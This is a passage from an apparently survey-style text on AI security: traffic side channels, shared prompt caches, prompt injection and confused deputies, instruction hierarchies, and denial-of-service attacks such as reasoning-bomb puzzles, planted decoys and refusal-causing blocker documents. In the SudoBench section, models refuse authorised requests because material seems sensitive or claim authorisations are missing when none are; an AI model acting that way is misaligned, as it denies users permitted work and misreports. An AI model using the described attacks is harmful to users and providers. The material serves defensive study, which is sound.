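When Alice talks to a chatbot over a café's wireless network, encryption prevents others on the network from reading the conversation, but it does not hide how much data is sent or when. Many services send their answers one token at a time, and each encrypted message is longer than its token by a fixed amount. An observer therefore sees a sequence of sizes and pauses that depends on the words.

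For *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), two Microsoft researchers recorded encrypted traffic from 28 models. They asked each model about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings and mixed in more than 11,000 unrelated questions. Then they trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timing alone. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98 percent on a scale where 100 means perfect separation of the money laundering questions from the others.

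Recognising a rare topic in real traffic is harder. McDonald and Bar Or considered a case where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5 to 20 percent of these conversations without any false alarms. They advise caution about this projection. A classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, more than 90 percent of the conversations it flagged would be about something else. However, an observer who followed the same person over many conversations could become more certain.

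The researchers tested three remedies. Padding each message with text of random length lowered one classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent for one model. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score for another model only from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, but worked much better for most others. Inserting fake messages had a similar effect but doubled or tripled the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think the padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, although none of the remedies hides the pattern completely. By November 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed fixes. Some other providers declined to, and several never replied.

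The underlying leak was still measurable a year later. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models running on their own server. They used only the traffic to identify which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as a summary or a piece of code, and were right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. They identified the model itself with 97.7 percent accuracy. Real conversations would be harder to classify, because the observer knew the possible categories in advance and the exchanges came from only 60 different prompts.

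The classic definition of confidentiality applies unchanged to such traffic. Alice and the provider are the authorised parties, but information about the conversation also reaches the observer, who is not authorised. Engineers knew about this kind of leak, called a side channel, long before language models. The fence theorem does not cover it because the theorem assumes that the attacker cannot see the timing of messages.

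### Prompts in a shared cache

Timing can also reveal one customer's prompt to another. A model must process the whole prompt before it answers, and many providers cache the results to save time. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the provider reuses the cached results and the answer starts sooner. When customers share a cache, an unusually quick answer can show that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

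In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether 17 API providers cached prompts and shared the cache between customers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They sent prompts of random letters from one account, sent prompts with the same beginning from another, and compared the second account's response times with those for entirely new prompts. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. After the team reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as giving each organisation its own cache.

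That fix works only if the provider can tell its customers apart. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between separate accounts that used them directly. But many people reach these companies through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models under its own credentials, so all of its users look like one organisation to the provider. When Fahey sent requests this way, he found cache sharing between users at all three companies. At Groq, every test prompt from one user produced a cache hit for another, while at OpenAI this happened in 4.8 percent of cases.

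Fahey used random prompts and showed only that one user could detect another's text in the cache, not that anyone had reconstructed a real prompt. This is still a breach in terms of Lampson's access matrix, because the provider enforces its rule correctly but assigns the row to OpenRouter instead of the individual user. The caches were separate again when users supplied their own credentials for each provider, which is a conventional remedy. Fahey also suggests that OpenRouter could pass on an identifier for each user, so that providers could separate the caches without requiring every user to open an account.

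## Experiments on access control

In the payroll database, ordinary code compares Erik's request with the access matrix. In many agents, no code outside the model does this, so the model has to work out whose instructions to follow and who may see which facts. Mistakes in these decisions predate language models. Researchers have tried to prevent them by training models to decide correctly, changing the models' architecture, and giving models different permissions for different users.

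### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers allowed it to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and found that it was allowed to write to that file, so the output replaced the billing records.

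According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because some customers had good reason to write to the compiler's directory. The engineers added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

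Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Lampson's access matrix also allows for. Tymshare would give the compiler a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply a ticket for the output file. A customer without a ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks.

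Alice's assistant is in the compiler's position when it forwards her bank statement, because it uses her authority to do what a stranger wants. Tickets help less here, because a language model has no separate lines of code for Alice's request and the stranger's sentence. The compiler's code writes statistics in one place and debugging output in another, so a programmer can attach the right ticket to each.

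### Commands and data in a database

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C wrote the article because many security professionals assumed that prompt injection could be remedied in a similar way to SQL injection.

That remedy is the parameterised query. Suppose a recruiter's program looks up job applicants by name. The programmer writes a command with a gap in it, such as "find the applicant whose name is ___", and the program sends the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command without the name, then compares the name with its records. If someone types "Smith; delete all applicants", the database searches for an applicant with that exact name and finds none. The same is true of any other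 wording, because the database never interprets the name as a command.

If a recruiter asks a language model to score a CV, the applicant can hide a sentence in it telling the model to approve the application. The software can put the CV between tags, but the model still predicts each token from the instructions, the tags and the CV together. David C concludes that training and tags can make an attack less likely to work, but that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is. Organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may need to avoid using a language model for that task.

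For other systems, David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If R stands for the set of operations a party may perform, the assistant has these rights after reading the stranger's email:

R = R(Alice) ∩ R(stranger)

The stranger may not read Alice's files or send mail in her name, so the assistant may not either. The assistant can still show Alice a summary. The rule would also stop the assistant from answering Bob unless Alice approved the reply.

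Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove that training cannot create a reliable boundary. Inside a model, a list of numbers represents each token. Suppose someone has to tell from these numbers whether a token came from a trusted source, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is:

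P = ½ (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of numbers for trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best method of telling the two kinds of text apart is wrong 5 percent of the time. In a standard model, a word has the same initial numbers in a system prompt and in an email, so the two distributions always overlap. In later layers, where the numbers also reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap but don't prove it.

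Their main theorem is that no finite amount of training can guarantee that a model makes the same decisions about tools however an attacker encodes a message, for example by adding meaningless characters. This doesn't show that every model will fail in practice. Making the same decisions also wouldn't be enough to protect Alice, because an assistant could do so by always forwarding her bank statement, however the stranger encoded the request. The theorem doesn't apply to systems in which a separate program authorises tool calls.

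### Measuring the separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures how well models separate instructions from data without involving an attacker. It inserts an unrelated request into ordinary tasks. In one task, the model has to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the inserted request is to say what a group of crows is called. If the request is among the instructions, the model should answer "murder". If it is in the text, the model should treat it as part of the text to be judged, and "murder" should not appear in the output.

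The separation score starts with all cases in which the model carries out the request when it is among the instructions. It is the share of these cases in which the model does not also carry it out when it is in the data. The team created 9,160 test cases and tried three ways of improving the score. These are the averages for seven open models:

| Method | Separation score | Requests carried out when among the instructions |
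|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best prompt wording | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, but the models then carried out only half of the requests they should have followed. A good prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8 to 95.3 percent without making the model less useful. The team warned that GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage because it had helped write the test cases. GPT-4 still carried out hundreds of requests that it should have treated as data.

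Larger models did not separate instructions from data any better. GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 without special prompts, and Llama 3 scored lower than Llama 2. The team suggests that more capable models tend to do both tasks because they can handle both at once. These models date from 2024 or earlier. The test is also a limited measure of security, because its requests are harmless and fixed, while an attacker can keep rewording a request until it works.

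### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, was the first large attempt to train this ability, and it used two kinds of examples. In the first, the instructions were compatible. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts at different levels of authority, and trained the model to follow all of them. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

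The training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to attacks by up to 63 percent. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30 percent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. For web pages, the researchers avoided the difficult cases by training the model to ignore every instruction on them. They expected the model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

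Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's newer method. It defines the hierarchy by the replies that each party allows. Let B₀ contain all possible replies. The parties are ranked in the order system, developer, user and tool, and Cᵢ contains the replies that satisfy the instructions of party i. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply remains, otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

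If the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in Spanish without the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, the model can't follow both, so it should ignore the user's instruction. Like the conflict definition of an attack, this rule would allow the stranger's request unless someone with more authority had forbidden it.

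The training tasks are simple enough for a short program to check the result, for example by searching a reply for the PIN. An attacking model writes a conflicting message, tests it on the model in training and revises it. Some requests only look forbidden, such as one for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential, and refusing them counts as a failure.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. The strongest evidence comes from 127 people whom OpenAI paid to attack the models and who could adapt their attacks as they went. Those who succeeded at a task shared a bounty, usually 510 dollars.

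| | Successful attackers | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 |
| After training, with a second model checking replies | 7.1% | 43 |

The training clearly made attacks harder, but it slightly reduced the quality of ordinary chat answers. In a comparison with answers from the older model o1, GPT-5-Mini's share of wins fell from 71 to 66 percent. The trained model scored 100 percent on a fixed set of prompt injections, yet determined people who adapted their attacks still succeeded at a rate of about one in fourteen. A file server that gave protected files to outsiders at that rate would count as broken. A perfect score on a fixed set therefore does not rule out success by people who adapt.

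Researchers are also adding levels to the hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and compares them with older security models, in which a program at a low level may not write to a higher one. The operating system enforces the rule in those systems, but a language model has to learn it from examples.

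### Marking data inside the model

Ye and colleagues found that models identify who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its role tag, which is one reason training works imperfectly. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the numbers that represent tokens of data. The software rotates them by 90 degrees, so that each pair of numbers (a, b) becomes (−b, a), and leaves the tokens of instructions as they are. The word "forward" then has different numbers in Alice's request than in a stranger's email. The stranger cannot imitate the numbers of an instruction, because the software applies the rotation according to where the text came from.

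ASIDE fine-tuned six small open models this way on ordinary examples without any attacks. Their separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of standard models with the same training, with little change in usefulness. On one test of instructions hidden in text, the average success rate of attacks fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent. On a harder test with unfamiliar attacks, it fell only from 45 to 36 percent. For one set of attacks by users, it did not change.

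A simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with perfect accuracy in the modified model's first layer. The initial overlap that Pant and colleagues describe had disappeared, yet the model still followed some injected instructions. It had information about who wrote a text, but nothing forced it to act on that information. The information still had an effect, since the model carried out nearly twice as many injected instructions when the team gave injected text the unrotated numbers.

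Natanzi and Tang list further ideas of this kind, such as blocks of text that the model cannot execute and attention mechanisms that take the source into account. They also suggest that an external program, rather than the model, decide which content may authorise an action.

### Telling the model who may do what

A model might decide better if the software told it exactly who wrote each text and what the user is allowed to do. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) first examined whether existing software does this by tracing the code of four related open-source agent systems, including the popular OpenClaw. All four check whether a message may reach the agent, but none gives the model a stable user identity or a list of the user's permissions. They also found no check that compares a tool call with those permissions. OpenClaw's developers made this choice deliberately because it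 is meant to be a personal assistant for one trusted person.

The benchmark is set in an invented consulting firm with six employees. For example, only the head of strategy may use personnel files, and consultants may use only their own clients' files. The benchmark contains 135 pairs of cases, and in each pair the same request is allowed in one case and forbidden in the other. In one pair, a memo asks the assistant to email a list of client contacts to a colleague. The software's label attributes the memo to a verified colleague in the first case and to an unverified outsider in the second. A model passes the pair only if it sends the list in the first case and not in the second, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

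The team tested ten models in April and May 2026:

| What the model receives | Both cases right | Acted in both | Acted in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither labels nor permissions | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Source labels | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| List of permissions | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% |
| Labels and permissions | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% |

In the remaining pairs, the models took the forbidden action but not the permitted one. Without labels or permissions, the models cannot distinguish the two cases, so the 5.8 percent is due to chance.

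The extra information mainly prevented forbidden actions and did little to help with permitted ones. Even with labels and permissions, the models failed to complete 37 percent of authorised requests. They often seemed to judge whether a file was too sensitive to share, rather than whether the user was allowed to have it. In 22 percent of the 500 failures on authorised requests that the team examined, the model refused because the material was sensitive (personnel data, for example), without mentioning whether the user had permission. In another 12 percent, it claimed that an authorisation was missing, although the software had not reported this.

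Some of the shortfall comes from the test, which stopped each attempt after five turns. Excluding the failures at that limit raises the share of completed authorised requests from 62.9 to 66.7 percent. The benchmark also allows any verified colleague to give the assistant a task within the user's permissions, which real companies might not allow.

GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98 percent of forbidden requests but completed only 33 to 61 percent of permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79 percent of the permitted requests but refused only 32 percent of the forbidden ones. In 25 of 300 runs, the models treated a false label or permission in a document as real. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions.

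Software that blocks every forbidden call can prevent all the wrongful actions, but it cannot make a call the model failed to request. Siu and colleagues calculated that the models would therefore get 62.9 percent of pairs right. The check is a simple lookup when the decision depends only on the user's permissions, but if it also depends on who wrote the memo, the software needs the kind of tracking that FIDES and CaMeL do to know which text caused the call.

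*LLMAC* (2026) nevertheless proposes using a language model to make access decisions. Companies currently base access rules on job roles, on attributes such as time and place, or on the wishes of each file's owner. A model could combine all three and explain its decisions, which could help an administrator write or understand a complicated policy. But a model that refuses authorised users because a file seems sensitive is a poor replacement for a permissions lookup as the final check.

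*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tests models on database queries, where a program can determine exactly whether a query accesses a forbidden table or column. It cites an earlier benchmark, OrgAccess, in which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted. *LLMAC* would rely on the ability to combine such rules.

### Permissions for a model's own knowledge

Software can block a tool call, but it cannot put an access check on a single fact in a model's parameters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*SudoLM*, 2024) tried to train such a check into the model. They divided its knowledge into public and privileged parts. A secret key of ten random tokens in the system prompt was meant to unlock the privileged part.

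One experiment restricted medical knowledge to users with a key. The researchers used about 7,320 questions and answers from an online medical forum and kept a fifth of them for testing. They trained the model to prefer a detailed answer if the key was present and a refusal if it was not. The key is technically a backdoor, but the model's owner plants it for authorised users.

The key is practically impossible to guess, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁵ possible keys. But the knowledge remains in the model's parameters, and a missing key only makes the model more likely to refuse, whereas a program won't open a protected file at all without the key. Anyone who can jailbreak the model may therefore not need the key. Authorised users can also share the key, and the owner would have to retrain the model to revoke it. If an application inserts the key for its users, they may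 be able to extract it like any other secret in a system prompt.

Liu and colleagues considered filtering the model's answers instead. They objected that a model that doesn't account for authorisation mixes public and privileged knowledge in its answers, so a filter would often have to reject the whole answer even when public knowledge would have been enough to answer the question.

Another approach stores the knowledge separately in adapters, which are small sets of additional parameters that developers train on new data and attach to an existing model. A company could train one adapter on sales data and another on personnel data, and load only those that the user may access. *Permit* (2026) describes this approach as close to the role-based access control that companies already use. Separate adapters give a stronger guarantee than a key, because a model cannot reveal what an adapter learned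 from personnel data if that adapter is not loaded. However, access applies to a whole adapter, so this approach cannot hide one record from someone who may see the rest of the adapter's data.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training and maintaining an adapter for each role takes a lot of resources as roles multiply. Five data domains already give 31 combinations of access to at least one domain. The paper instead controls a single model by intervening in its internal activity, without fine-tuning. This avoids training and maintaining separate adapters, but the same parameters then serve everyone, so the protection again depends on the model's behaviour.

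Researchers also disagree about what a permission should apply to. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) gives each role r a set A(r) of permitted requests, including those it inherits from lower roles. The model should answer requests in A(r) and refuse all others. This is the access matrix with questions as its resources, but people can ask for the same fact in countless ways or, like Erik, work it out from permitted answers. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) therefore bases the decision on the user's permissions and the knowledge needed to answer the question. It trains the model itself to reason about authorisation, which requires the model to recognise what an answer would reveal.

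### An assistant for sales and personnel files

Companies can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping confidential facts in documents rather than in the model. Suppose the company with the payroll database introduces an assistant that searches 400 sales files and 100 personnel files. Access depends on a person's role, which *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009) defines as a set of transactions that a user may perform within an organisation. Gustav, a salesman, may read the sales files, and Dana may read both.

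Gustav asks why sales in the north fell in March. Two documents are relevant. A sales report shows that visits to customers dropped from 60 to 15. A note in a personnel file records that Hanna, who covers the region, has been on sick leave since February.

The company could have the software exclude all 100 personnel files before it searches for Gustav. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) uses roles and clearance levels in assistants of this kind. The model then receives only the sales report and answers that there were fewer visits. Let D be the whole collection, D(u) the files that user u may read, and q the question. If the software searches only D(u), every possible answer has the same probability as if the other files did not exist:

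P(answer | q, D) = P(answer | q, D(u))

This is noninterference for the forbidden files, and it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Gustav can't get the model to reveal Hanna's illness by claiming to be Dana, asking repeatedly or using a jailbreak, because the illness is not mentioned in the context.

The guarantee depends on the surrounding system. The permissions must be correct, the model must not have learned from the personnel files, and no shared memory or cache may carry over information from Dana's sessions. The software must also search with Gustav's rights, not those of an account that can read everything, and it must exclude the files he cannot read before it selects the best matches. If it selects the five best matches from all 500 files and then removes the forbidden ones, Gustav may get two results instead of five and learn that three files he cannot read are relevant to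 his question.

Alternatively, the company could give the model both documents and a system prompt telling it not to reveal personnel information to sales staff. A good model will usually comply, but Gustav can keep asking, and Dong and colleagues found that even a strict written policy did not prevent every leak. A refusal can also reveal information. If Gustav asks about sales and the assistant replies that it cannot discuss personnel matters, he can guess that the reason involves Hanna.

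One advantage of the instruction is that the model could use the information about the sick leave to steer Gustav away from the false conclusion that Hanna has been neglecting her customers. With the filter, nothing in the model's input shows that its answer is misleading. The company could solve this by having Dana add a note to the sales files that the region is short-staffed until May, so that a person decides what sales staff may know and the model only passes it on.

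Filtering controls which files the model can read for a user, not what it does with them. If a colleague mentions Hanna's illness in a sales report, the filter will let the report through. The problem is more serious when Dana uses the assistant, because the sales files might include a customer's email with a hidden instruction to send out the personnel files. The filter correctly gives the assistant Dana's rights, which makes the assistant a confused deputy. To prevent this, the software would have to reduce those rights once the assistant had read the email, as David C recommends.

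### Verified users and restricted capabilities

AI companies also use access control for requests that could help either a defender or an attacker. An engineer repairing a vulnerability and an intruder trying to exploit it may ask the same question. A model that refuses both is of little use to the engineer, so OpenAI gives some users more help after checking who they are.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme in February, together with a new coding model. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, this model refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can analyse compiled software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company planned to admit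 thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who may use their most sensitive capabilities.

For the next model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI distinguished between default access and access for verified defenders. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* describes a further variant:

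| Access | Safeguards | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | standard | general work and programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | fewer refusals for verified defenders | most defensive work, such as code review and malware analysis |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | more permissive | work by a smaller group of highly verified defenders |

It is not obvious what the protected resource is, but for GPT-5.5-Cyber it can be the model itself. A server can check whether an account may use the model, as it would for a database, and the access matrix applies unchanged. Accounts still need the usual protections, since anyone who steals one gets its permissions. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive cyber models to protect their accounts against phishing.

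Trusted Access to GPT-5.5 gives verified users answers that a classifier would otherwise block. Nobody can list these answers in advance, so a classifier has to judge which requests ask for them. Even if the account check works perfectly, an unverified user can still get a restricted answer when the classifier mistakes the question for ordinary programming.

Verification also does not establish what the user intends to do. According to Pulse 2.0, the programme still blocks activities such as stealing credentials and breaking into other people's systems without authorisation, even for verified users. But the same request to test a server can be legitimate for one server and criminal for another, depending on whether the owner has consented, and an identity check does not establish that consent.

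Knowledge is a poor choice for the protected resource because a verified user can pass an answer on, just as Dana can tell a neighbour the director's salary. Similarly, if a company answered only a verified virologist's questions about a pathogen, the virologist could share the answers. However, the company can control the work its model does, such as spending hours searching a program for flaws or planning an experiment. The protected resource is then a service, like the payment run that only Dana may start, although its boundary is much harder to define than that of the payment run.

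Such a service can also have a confused deputy. When a verified defender asks an agent to analyse malicious software, the agent reads text that the software's author wrote. If the agent follows an instruction in that text, it acts with the defender's permissions. These include access to a model that refuses fewer requests, which the software's author could not have obtained from OpenAI.

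## Experiments on availability

Attackers can stop authorized users from getting what they need from an AI service by using up its computing capacity or by making the model refuse questions it should answer. They can also leave the service running but make someone else pay for unnecessary work. Researchers call all three attacks denial of service, although only using up capacity clearly meets the classic definition of a breach of availability.

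### Why some requests cost more than others

In a traditional denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends so many requests that the server has no bandwidth or connections left for anyone else. Operators can respond by limiting requests per sender. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such flooding with attacks in which one well-formed request of ordinary size causes disproportionate computation. Some older programs have the same weakness, for example when a particular text makes a pattern search extremely slow.

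A language model generates tokens until it meets a stopping condition, so the length of its output depends on what the request is about. Reasoning models also work through a problem in writing before they answer, and many services hide this text from the user. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as:

C ≈ κ · (L_input + L_reasoning + L_answer)

Each L is a number of tokens, and κ is the cost of processing one token. The user chooses the length of the input, but the reasoning can be hundreds of times longer.

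Suppose a service can generate 1,000,000 tokens a minute, enough for 2,000 ordinary answers of 500 tokens each. If attackers send 50 requests a minute that each produce 10,000 tokens, they use half the capacity, and the service can answer only 1,000 ordinary questions. Fewer than 5 percent of the requests come from the attackers, so a limit on the number of requests would probably miss them, especially if they spread these requests across 50 accounts.

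### From sponge examples to reasoning models

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, were among the first to attack neural networks with inputs designed to use as much time and energy as possible. One of their methods sends many inputs, keeps the slowest and varies them, so it needs only the response time. Unusual text is slow to process because a model has single tokens for common words but splits rare strings into many tokens. A single typing mistake can increase the number of tokens in a sixteen-letter word from four to seven. The inputs they found often increased the time and energy that language models needed by a factor of 30. An input of 50 characters raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

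Attackers can make reasoning models do more extra computation with a short prompt, and the text no longer has to look strange. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short puzzles that keep other models reasoning for a long time. Measuring the full reasoning would have taken up to 191 seconds per candidate puzzle, so they trained a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from a model's internal activity in about 0.2 milliseconds. Ten models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, generated an average of 18,759 tokens per puzzle, six to seven times as many as for ordinary questions.

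These puzzles are hard to filter out. In a test with the open model Qwen3-32B, checks on the input and the output together flagged only 1.6 percent of them. The ten models used an average of 11,926 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. An attack therefore uses only about 1.6 times as many tokens as a legitimate hard question, and the main difference is that the attacker does not want the answer.

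To estimate the effect on other users, the team simulated a server that handles one request at a time and allows up to 32,000 tokens per response. When puzzles made up 10 percent of the requests, they took 64.3 percent of the computing time, and the server answered 4.28 ordinary questions per minute instead of 8.52. Even at 1 percent of requests, the puzzles took 20.7 percent of the time. Commercial servers process many requests in parallel, so the exact figures may not apply to them, but the imbalance is the same as in the example of the 50 attackers.

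### Problems planted in web pages

An attacker can also slow down someone else's assistant without sending it any requests. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) put a long calculation and a pretext for solving it into text that a model retrieves. Suppose Alice asks about the hospital's visiting hours and her assistant finds such a page. The model works through the calculation in its hidden reasoning and then gives her the correct hours, so she notices at most a delay.

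The best decoys have many small steps that the model can check as it goes. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku, but 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which people find far harder.

Kumar and colleagues tested chatbots on factual questions and coding agents on programming tasks. For the agents, the figures below come from decoys in skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of task:

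| | Normal reasoning tokens | With a decoy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, questions with long web texts | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| o1, questions with short passages | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7× |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 186 | 795 | 4.3× |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 622 | 2.8× |

The factors can be misleading. The decoy added about 7,000 tokens in both tests of o1, and the factor of 46 is larger only because short passages normally require so little reasoning. For Claude Code, the factor of 2.8 understates the extra work, because its other output also rose, from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens. A developer who monitored only the quality of the results would have found nothing wrong, because the accuracy of o1's answers hardly changed and the agents' programs still passed all their tests.

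Newer models were not more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, generated 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three commercial and open-source filters for prompt injection did not flag the decoys. Using another model to remove irrelevant text from the page was effective against decoys that the attacker had blended into the subject matter, but roughly halved the accuracy of the answers.

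Whether such a slowdown breaches availability depends on when the user needs the answer. At 100 tokens a second, the decoy in the long web texts would make o1 reason for more than a minute instead of 6 seconds. Alice can wait that long for the visiting hours, but a car that recognises a pedestrian one second late may be unable to stop. Gu and colleagues argue that one cannot tell from a model's slowdown factor alone whether the system around it will fail. Failure also depends on how much time the system has to spare, whether delays accumulate, and what the system does when a result arrives late.

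### Runaway bills

If a service has enough capacity, the extra work may only cost money. Security researchers call an attack meant to run up costs "denial of wallet". The provider pays for long reasoning under a flat-rate subscription, while developers billed by the token pay for it themselves.

The simplest method is to steal credentials. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a theft from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2026, intruders stole a key that gave programs access to METR's model accounts. They used credits worth $600,000, and nobody noticed for weeks. METR was not paying for the credits, and the models remained available. The intruders stole tokens through an ordinary failure of access control.

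A denial-of-wallet attack can also work without a stolen key. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied an attacker who controls the results of one tool that an agent already uses, such as a document search. The tool returns a long page and suggests fetching the next one. Many agents send the whole conversation to the model again at each step, so the customer pays for the first page every time. If the initial prompt has P tokens and each of N calls adds a result of T tokens, the total input is:

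N · P + T · N(N − 1)/2

An agent that resends its prompt and all earlier results with each call uses 58,000 input tokens over 20 calls, given a 1,000-token prompt and 200-token results. If an attacker inflates each result to 10,000 tokens, the total rises to 1.92 million. At $3 per million tokens, the cost rises from 17 cents to $5.76. Doubling the number of calls would roughly quadruple the $5.76.

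Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with models from six families. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times as large as the input to the first call. This ratio overstates the damage, because even a harmless session grows well beyond its first call. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, about 136 times as much as the most expensive harmless session, which cost 2.5 cents. The amount is small for one session, but an agent may run thousands of them.

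Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes a related attack, from the study *Beyond Max Tokens*, that raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The agent still completed its task, so nothing appeared wrong.

Costs can also grow out of control without an attacker. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant. A financial company's agent found a corrupted entry in a ledger, and the tool for formatting it failed. The agent kept retrying, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. It also disrupted live business transactions, so the company lost availability too.

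An attack that only costs the company money is not what Saltzer and Schroeder called denial of use, because the service keeps running. But if the company has set a budget, the attack can exhaust it and stop the service for everyone. In both cases, the agent is another confused deputy, because it spends its owner's money on behalf of someone with no right to it.

### Documents and phrases that cause refusals

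An attacker can also suppress an answer by making the model decline to give it. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) did this in *Machine Against the RAG* by adding a single "blocker" document to a large collection. A hotel owner, for example, might post one review to stop an assistant from summarising guests' complaints.

The blocker starts with the expected question so that the search finds it. The rest is a string of 50 tokens. To improve the string, the attacker repeatedly tries several replacements for one token, asks the question with each, and keeps the version whose answer is closest to a chosen refusal. The attacker does not need to know the model's internals, and the string contains no instruction that a filter might recognise.

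Shafran and colleagues tested whether adding a hostile document to a collection could stop a system from answering a question. They used 100 questions on each of two collections, one with 2.6 million documents and the other with 8.8 million. They counted a question as blocked only if the system had answered it before they added the document and did not answer it afterwards. Although only one of the five documents retrieved for each question was hostile, they blocked between 28 and 73 percent of the questions on six small open models. In a trial with ten questions per model, they blocked three on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o. These models are now old, and the attacker had to know the exact wording of the question. However, models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to block, presumably because they refused more readily.

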